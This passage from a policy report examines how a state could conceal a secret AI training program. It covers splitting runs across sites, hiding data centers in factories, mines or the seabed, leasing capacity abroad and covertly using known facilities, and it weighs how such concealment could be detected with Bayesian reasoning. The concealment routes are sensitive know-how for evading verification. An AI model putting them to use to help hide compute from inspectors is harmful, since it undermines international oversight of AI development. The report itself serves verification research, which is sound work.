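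*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar run, which trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States using internet links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The largest models are more than a hundred times bigger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it is unclear how far such training can keep up with frontier models, but that the trend is bad for any inspection system that relies on large, identifiable sites.

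Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimated the cost of splitting a run into much smaller pieces. The example is a training run of 10²⁷ operations, which would keep about 20,000 H100s busy for two years. With a connection of 1 gigabit per second at each site, it would need:

| H100s per site | Sites if splitting cost nothing | Sites with the cost of splitting | Sites if memory is also limited |
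|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,235 | 1,313 | 33,838 |
| 128 | 155 | 174 | 193 |
| 2,048 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

The efficiency penalty is only 6 to 20% if each site has enough memory for a full copy of the model. It becomes enormous for 16-chip sites built within the memory limit in one proposed treaty. A secret program would have no reason to follow that limit, and sites of 5,000 H100e would have plenty of memory anyway. Lost efficiency would therefore probably not stop a state from splitting the small program across 20 or 30 sites.

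Upkeep might be a bigger problem. Parshall assumes that every 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year. For 100,000 chips, that is about 17 repairs a day, so the state would have to send technicians from site to site or hire more of them. Each additional technician, electrician or internet provider might also reveal the sites to outsiders.

### A data center inside a factory

The state could put a data center inside a working factory, which already has a large power connection, guards and steady truck traffic. Builders would not have to clear land and might not need a new power line. Most of the construction records would never exist, and a satellite search for new sites would miss the data center. The state would still have to obtain the chips and remove the heat they produce. A detailed image might show far more cooling equipment than the factory needs, although this would be harder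 to judge at a chemical plant that already had cooling towers.

The factory also has to be big enough. Parshall assumes the extra load would be noticeable unless the factory used at least five times as much power as the hidden computers. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States could hide 20,000 H100s and their cooling, which would use 32 MW. These sites are refineries, steel mills, smelters, chemical complexes and chip factories, all in heavily documented industries.

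China has more heavy industry, so it has more possible hosts. By the same rule, an aluminum smelter that draws 770 MW could hide about 154 MW. The small program would need two smelters of that size and the large one about 16, assuming cooling and other losses add 20% to the IT power.

The factory could instead cut production to free up electricity, leaving its metered total unchanged. But a smelter that gave up 154 MW would produce about 100,000 fewer tonnes of aluminum a year. Parshall notes that such cuts would appear in production statistics and emissions reports. A state could falsify both, but it would also have to deceive the factory's customers and suppliers, who would know how much metal the factory was selling and how much raw material it was buying.

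Utilities can find much smaller hidden loads than these. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%. Parshall's analysis likewise assumes that inspectors can trust the meters. China's state-owned grid companies could probably find a hidden data center easily but would have no reason to tell anyone.

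Inspectors with the right to enter factories would not need the meters. For a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site by random visits, they would need approximately:

number of inspections ≈ 3 × possible hosts ÷ hidden sites

Parshall estimates that fewer than 1,000 American sites could each hide 2,048 H100s. A program of 100,000 H100s would need 49 such sites, so about 60 visits should be enough to find at least one, if inspectors who enter the right factory always find the computers. Outsiders can't make such visits in China, but they could at least use a list of possible hosts to choose which satellite images to buy.

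In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser describe this as the easiest form of concealment they considered. They point out that the equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and that nobody would be surprised to see workers coming and going.

### Underground and underwater sites

A data center in a mine or an excavated cavern would have no roof for an analyst to examine, and its builders could pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering. It would still need power, entrances, ventilation and somewhere to release its heat. Cooling the small program with water that warms by 10°C would take almost 5 cubic meters of water per second. A pipe, a river outlet or a group of cooling towers of that capacity would be hard to explain at a mine that produced little.

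Sensors can also pick up vibrations from underground fans and compressors, but only near the site. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search for sites, and note that dampening the vibrations could prevent detection. The main drawbacks for the builder would be excavation and the extra time it takes.

Underwater data centers already exist on a small scale. They are sealed capsules on the seabed, connected to shore by a power and data cable. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan. It also has a partly submerged site near Shanghai that was using 2.3 MW in May 2026, about 1% of what the small program would need.

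Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a frontier model underwater with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. They estimate it would take 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Submarine cables could supply the power, since they routinely carry gigawatts. Cooling is also easier than on land.

Repairs would be much harder on the seabed. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted every half hour. Fixing many faults means reseating a connector or cleaning an optical fiber by hand, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule underwater. Microsoft left 864 servers underwater off Orkney for two years and fewer than 1% failed, but it could not repair those that did, and it ended the project in 2024.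 A state could install many spare chips and connections instead, but this would be very expensive and involve long delays.

Satellites would probably not detect a finished underwater site, because in most coastal waters the heat would disperse before reaching the surface. Underwater microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km to pick it up, which is usually inside China's territorial sea. Construction would be much easier to detect. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that such a site needs. These ships carry transponders. The yards that can build large pressure vessels are also few and well known. If the state had to keep raising capsules for repair, the ships would keep returning to the same place.

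Teague and colleagues conclude that a determined state could build such a site, but that doing so would make sense only if concealment mattered more than cost or performance. They consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more attractive.

### Beijing Military City

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a real construction site could be hiding a data center. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with human-level abilities.

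Construction Briefing (2025), citing a Financial Times report, describes satellite images of construction work across 6 square kilometers, about 30 km southwest of Beijing. Global Construction Review's *China building 'doomsday fortress' 10 times bigger than Pentagon* adds that more than 100 cranes were operating there. NDTV's *Video Shows Construction Of China's Military Site 10 Times Bigger Than Pentagon* reports that deep holes are also visible.

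Military experts suspect that the holes are for bunkers, and a former US intelligence official told the Financial Times that the complex is probably a new command center. Defense Mirror's *China Building New Military Command Center* reports that Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, began his assessment with "if confirmed". The purpose of the holes is therefore an inference, and linking them to an AI program would require a further one.

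Webster argues that the command center would explain the heavy security, that the site has room to expand, and that a nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. He also argues that training works best on a single large campus. These points show the site might be suitable, but they would be just as true if it contained no AI chips.

Teague and colleagues calculate that 150 MW of heat released underwater would warm a calm lake by about 0.7°C, and by 2.4°C in summer, when the water mixes less. They therefore consider lakes a poor place to hide an underwater data center. If Epoch AI is right that splitting a training run across 23 sites makes it at most 5% longer, the state would not need to put everything on one campus.

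Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities at the site, though he calls his review preliminary and non-specialist. He adds that a covert program would try to hide such evidence, which is true, but equally true of any other guarded site in China. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) had said only that China "may be considering" an AGI campus there. He also found little public evidence that the Chinese state saw an AGI breakthrough as a threat that called for extreme measures.

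Secrecy rules would keep most construction records of a military site out of public view, but a data center the size of the small program would need a large substation, several power lines and a lot of cooling equipment. Analysts could still look for these in new images, and in archived ones taken while the foundations were open.

### Capacity abroad

If a secret program used chips in another country, searches of Chinese customs records, electricity data and construction filings, and of satellite images of China, would find nothing. The same signals would appear in the host country, where the records are often easier to obtain. But the data center would probably be a known commercial site there, so outsiders would see the site but not who the real customer was. The small program would equal about 5% of the almost 4 GW that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese internet companies to lease abroad by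 2029.

A customer could also split a training run across several cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks, because each part of the run stays below the size that a company has to report.

Few proposed AI agreements deal with this. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two would make computing providers verify their customers' identities, and only one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement. The main drawback for the builder is losing control, because the host government could order the operator to cut the customer off. This makes the option more plausible for a company than for a military program.

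### Secret use of known data centers

Suppose a ministry quietly took over 100,000 H100e in data centers that a telecom carrier or internet company already ran. The chip counts, company accounts, project filings and satellite images would all be correct, and none would change after the takeover.

Parshall borrows the terms "completeness" and "correctness" from arms control. Completeness means that inspectors have found all the chips, and correctness means that the chips are doing what their owner declared. Almost every method in the previous sections tests completeness, but a secret user of a known data center is a failure of correctness.

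The extra work might raise the site's power use if the chips had been idle. An analyst with thermal images might see a quiet data center become busy, but an ordinary new customer would have the same effect. If the chips were already busy, even power use would stay the same.

Commercial users might notice the lost capacity. The large program would take 38% of the computing in the ministry's September 2026 total, which would probably cause shortages and push up rental prices. The small program would take only 4%, and because many Chinese computing centers are barely used, it might not displace anyone.

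More detailed measurements would not resolve this either. Parshall cites research by Kimpson and colleagues showing that changes in power use over time, measured at a data center's meter, can distinguish training a model from running a finished one. But a ministry's training run would look like a company's. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the distinctive data traffic of a training run stays inside the building, while the traffic that leaves it is modest and easy to disguise.

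A secret user might not need to keep the same chips throughout a training run. Douillard and colleagues tested adding extra chips to a run only at certain times, as might happen at night. In one experiment, the extra chips cut the training time by 38% without making the model worse. A state could therefore use whatever capacity its companies had free, without dedicating any particular building to the secret work.

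Under the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten studied, inspectors would use access to the site to check how chips are used. They would watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic inside the building, and rerun some of the declared work to see if the results match. Outsiders lack this access, so they would have to rely on people and documents, such as an employee who talks or a university's published rental contracts.

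This option has drawbacks for the state too. Company engineers would probably learn that they had an unusual customer, and displacing commercial users would slow down the industry the government is trying to build. The program also could not be larger than the known fleet. The ministry's total for September 2026 works out to about 2.6 million H100e. Outsiders who trust that figure can treat it as an upper limit on the computing the state could take over this way, but they can't tell from it how much the state already uses.

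## How to combine the signals

An analyst looking for a hidden program would usually have several signals to combine. An odd project filing is stronger evidence if a satellite image shows heavy cooling equipment on the same plot. Similarly, finding nothing in six kinds of records is stronger evidence against a hidden program than finding nothing in one. How much the extra signals add depends on whether they can fail for the same reason and on how many ordinary sites look suspicious.

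### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to apply using odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. For example, a probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9.

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if the program exists ÷ chance of the evidence if it doesn't

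Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 multiplies the odds that a hidden program exists by ten. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If several pieces of evidence are independent, the analyst multiplies their ratios. The starting probability, called the prior, has to come from general knowledge, and reasonable people can disagree about it. The probabilities in the worked examples below are illustrative, not estimates about China.

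### When nothing turns up

Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% probability that China has a secret program of a certain size. The analyst checks construction records, satellite images and electricity data. Each would reveal such a program half the time and never gives a false alarm, so finding nothing in one of them has a likelihood ratio of 0.5.

If the three signals are independent, finding nothing in any of them lowers the odds from 1/9 to 1/9 × 0.5³ = 1/72, a probability of about 1.4%. If they always fail together, the second and third searches add no information, and the odds fall only to 1/18, a probability of about 5%.

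The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a single decision by the government defeats every signal, and that each signal otherwise misses the program one time in six. Each still reveals the program half the time overall, but:

chance of finding nothing = 0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)^(number of signals)

| Signals checked without result | Independent | 40% chance of a shared failure | Always fail together |
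|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 4.3% | 5.3% |

With the shared failure, checking a hundred more signals of the same kind wouldn't get the analyst below 4.3%. It would be better to look for one signal that the government's decision doesn't affect.

A secrecy order could realistically make several signals fail together. It can keep a project off the public investment platform, out of open tenders and out of suppliers' announcements, so an analyst could find nothing in all three places because of one decision. Hiding the computers in a smelter would likewise weaken the evidence from satellite images, construction records and electricity data. The chip balance depends less on these choices, but its margin of error is far too wide to reveal the small reference program.

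Hiding one signal can strengthen another. A factory that secretly supplied a data center from its own power plant might have to sell less electricity to the grid, and Parshall points out that the grid operator meters those sales. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, notes that few companies know how to build underwater data centers, so a state that used them to avoid satellites would have to rely on one company's staff to keep the secret.

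The size of the program matters as much as the independence of the signals. If each of the three signals had only a 5% chance of revealing the small program, finding nothing would lower the probability from 10% to 8.7%, even if the signals were fully independent. The prior matters too. An analyst who started at 50% would end at 11% if the original three signals were independent, and at 33% if they always failed together.

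### When a site looks suspicious

When secret sites are rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate sites is secret, and a test flags 90% of secret sites and 2% of ordinary ones. On average it will flag 0.9 secret sites and about 20 ordinary ones, so a flagged site has only about a 4% chance of being secret. A flag multiplies the odds that a site is secret by 45 (the likelihood ratio), but those odds started at 1 to 999. People who forget this starting frequency, called the base rate, tend to treat every flagged site as a discovery.

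A second independent source with the same accuracy would multiply the odds by 45 again and raise the probability to 67%. But the analyst usually can't be sure that a secret site exists at all, and this makes a large difference:

| Independent sources that flag the site | One secret site certainly exists | 10% chance that one exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 67% | 17% |
| 3 | 99% | 90% |

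Requiring two sources to agree also means missing more real sites. If each flags 90% of them, both will flag only 81%.

The second source needs to make different mistakes from the first. If one satellite classifier misclassifies a factory as a data center, another probably would too. If the second classifier wrongly flagged half of the ordinary sites that the first had flagged, its likelihood ratio would be only 1.8, and the probability would rise from 4% to 7.5%.

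A good second source is one that could have contradicted the first. At Ajman, the Federation of American Scientists found that satellite images disagreed with the developer's construction dates. A news article based on the developer's press release could not have revealed that. Radar satellites could also serve as a second source. They work at night and through clouds, and comparing two radar images taken at different times can show whether something has disturbed a road (Korda 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). Fresh traces of heavy trucks at a supposedly canceled data center would be evidence that doesn't depend on what its roof looks like.

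### China's missile silos and tunnels

Researchers outside government have spent decades combining weak evidence about China's nuclear forces, with at least one striking success and at least one conclusion that went far beyond the evidence.

The successful case is the 2021 discovery of China's missile silo fields, which began with a short video of a military exercise on Chinese state television. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists matched features in the video to satellite images and found a previously unknown missile training area of 1,000 square kilometers, where inflatable domes covered new types of silos. Within a month, Korda and others had found three more fields with room for 320 silos by looking for similar domes. US Strategic Command soon confirmed the discoveries.

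The domes kept out the desert weather and blocked the view from above, but they also gave researchers something easy to search for. Hardly anything else in a desert looks like rows of inflatable domes, so they had a very high likelihood ratio as evidence of silos. The researchers also had only a limited claim to defend, since images could show how many silos China was building but not how many would hold missiles.

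In 2010, Kristensen and Robert Norris estimated from budget documents, treaty data and other open sources that the United States had 5,100 nuclear warheads. Just before they published, the US government declassified the true number, 5,113. Their estimate was close, but the United States releases far more about its nuclear forces than China does.

In 2011, Phillip Karber, a Georgetown University researcher who had been a senior Pentagon strategist during the Cold War, inferred too much from public evidence about China's nuclear arsenal. China had revealed in 2009 that it had 3,000 miles of tunnels for its nuclear forces. Karber and his students spent three years translating hundreds of documents and searching satellite images, according to Vice. They also used blog posts and Chinese TV dramas, according to Newser's *College Students Map China's Nuclear Tunnels*. Karber concluded that China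 might have as many as 3,000 warheads, about ten times the estimate of US intelligence agencies. The study circulated at the Pentagon and prompted a congressional hearing.

Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, called the estimate "off by an order of magnitude". Acton (2011), in *An Alternative Explanation to the "Underground Great Wall"* (Carnegie Endowment), argued that a country as worried about a first strike as China might well dig 3,000 miles of tunnels to protect a small force. Around 1980, the United States similarly planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters so that an attacker would not know which ones to hit. Assuming one missile per shelter would have overestimated the number of missiles by a factor of 23.

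The tunnels therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose China had a 60% chance of digging them if it had 3,000 warheads and a 40% chance if it had 300. An analyst who had thought 3,000 warheads 5% likely should then have raised that probability to only about 7%.

Zhang objected in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"* that Karber had extrapolated from decades-old estimates. Newer information on China's stocks of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that warheads need, pointed to a few hundred weapons, which was hard to reconcile with Karber's number. Fissile material limits the size of a nuclear arsenal much as chips limit the size of an AI program. In 2025 the US Department of Defense still put China's stockpile at a little over 600 warheads.

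Karber also relied on a bad source. Lewis (2011) writes that Karber had not checked the original document behind the claim about the size of the arsenal. Gregory Kulacki, a colleague of Lewis, did check it, and Lewis concluded that the document was clearly unreliable. Acton notes that Lewis had already traced the origin of such media reports by 2004. Many articles that repeat one unreliable document count as only one piece of evidence.

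Karber's team had good evidence for the tunnels but not for what was in them. The silo researchers claimed only what their images could support, and an organisation with its own sources then confirmed it. The theory about Beijing Military City has the same weakness as the tunnel argument. Bloomberg was more careful about the data centers in Xinjiang. It reported that they planned to use banned chips but did not claim that the chips had arrived.

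### Could a secret AI program stay hidden?

Most of the debate about secret AI programs concerns international agreements, under which inspectors would have access that outsiders lack. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could check compliance on its own if fully developed. Three use technology: security features in the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

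Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, open-source information, financial audits and supplier data only as supplements, because each is very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade.

They also argue that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a sensible violator will choose the easiest way around it. Suppose outsiders had an 80% chance of finding a new campus, a 40% chance of finding a data center inside a factory, and a 5% chance of noticing a secret user in a known data center. A government that knew these odds would choose the last option, so better satellite images would not raise the overall chance of detection above 5%. The government might still take a bigger risk if the safest option was too small or too expensive, or if it misjudged the odds.

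Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". They think secret sites may be hard to find and distributed training will let many sites train a model together, while only a few companies make the chips. But they assume substantial political will for an agreement, and without an agreement outsiders can't count Huawei's output.

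*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still finds that governments could probably verify many agreements. With a serious effort, rules for AI in data centers could be verifiable within a few years. One way would be to install special hardware in the data centers, but this would help only at sites that inspectors know about.

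*AI 2040* considers a secret project of about 500,000 H100e, half the size of the large reference program. It states with very high confidence that no such project would remain by 2040, when its scenario includes working lie detectors and better ways to verify what AI systems are doing. It also describes detection as very likely without these technologies, but with less confidence. The scenario's agreement is made in 2029, which leaves about eleven years for detection. A 20% chance of detection each year would give a 91% chance over that period, although the project would still have about a 51% chance of going undetected for the first three years.

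*Introducing Plan A*, an article on the same scenario, reports that the team expects a joint US-Chinese effort to find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in huge data centers, and inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The missing 1.5% would still be important, because it would be 3 million H100e of the 200 million that the scenario assumes for early 2029, equal to three large reference programs. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a team member writes that more work could significantly improve the team's analysis of secret projects.

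*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly concludes that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that anyone could hide a training run split among many sites. The argument assumes that an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development is in force. MIRI campaigns for such an agreement.

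Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful because they think nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of up to 100,000 H100e. Some treaty skeptics go further and argue that AI isn't inherently hard to hide, and that frontier projects are visible today only because current methods need enormous clusters of chips. If the same capabilities required a tenth of the computing, a project that now needs the large program would fit into the small one.

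These positions conflict less than they seem to. The optimists mostly have in mind large projects that inspectors and intelligence agencies would search for over many years, while the doubters are thinking of smaller projects or of a state that hides its projects well. None of the optimists argues that outsiders could find a small program using public data alone.

### Researchers who disappear

Some people doubt that any government has started a secret project to build advanced AI, because the leading researchers are still in public view. If a government had recruited them, they would presumably have stopped publishing and left their companies.

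This kind of reasoning has worked before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. But fission research was a small field, and its leading scientists stopped publishing at about the same time. AI is a much larger field, and its companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

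A secret project might also need few well-known researchers. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4 and 287 contributors overall, according to a count by Baker and colleagues that excludes Microsoft staff. Suppose China had 5,000 well-known AI researchers and 5% of them stopped publishing each year for ordinary reasons. If another 85 stopped because they joined a secret project, the number would rise from 250 to 335. An analyst might notice the increase but could easily attribute it to commercial secrecy.

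The bigger weakness is that the researchers could work on the project at their usual company, under their usual titles, and keep publishing less important results. If 70% of secret projects would leave the researchers in place, seeing no disappearances would have a likelihood ratio of 0.7, which would lower a 10% prior only to 7%. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten found that two of the eight proposals they compared would monitor where AI researchers work.

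Most of the more than 100,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build the first atomic bombs. Even Harry Truman, who had been vice president, learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Similarly, the electricians and cooling engineers at a secret data center would not need to know who would use it. But the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos.

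### What spies, informants and inspectors could add

Non-public sources differ mainly in how much cooperation they require. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten ways of detecting violations, starting with those that require the suspected country to grant little or no access, such as spying. Inspections need the government's consent.

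Intelligence agencies could try to obtain records that Chinese institutions already hold, such as the industry ministry's monitoring data, the grid companies' meter readings or the securities regulator's files on withheld disclosures. Any of these might reveal more than years of satellite images. For comparison, Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself.

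However, Koopmanschap and Barten say that public information gives little idea of what the agencies could detect by combining all their methods. Agencies also rarely announce that they have looked for something and found nothing, so their silence is weak evidence for outsiders.

Informants could reveal who uses a data center, which even a perfect analysis of the site may not show. A leak becomes more likely as more people know about the program. If each person had an independent 0.5% chance of exposing it, the chance of a leak would be 14% for a team of 30 and 76% for a team of 287. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs. They also expect a violator to choose a small, well-vetted group and keep it under surveillance. The chances would then not be independent, as this calculation assumes, because fear of the same security service would discourage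 everyone from talking.

AI may make human sources more valuable in another way. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap and flood the information environment with disinformation and noise. Korda also worries about manipulated satellite images and reckless work by untrained analysts. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidate sites, raising the false alarm rate from 2% to 6% would reduce the chance that a flagged site is real from about 4% to 1.5%.

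Inspections would solve much of the false alarm problem. The test in that example flags about 21 sites, and inspectors could visit all of them. Public data would then only need to produce a list short enough to check. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest using satellite images and open-source information to select sites for inspection.

Under an agreement, a refusal to cooperate could count as evidence, as it can in nuclear inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps, from requests for clarification to focused investigations and temporary shutdowns of AI clusters. Without an agreement, China would have no duty to let anyone in. It would refuse access to a military base whether or not there were AI chips inside, so the refusal would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.
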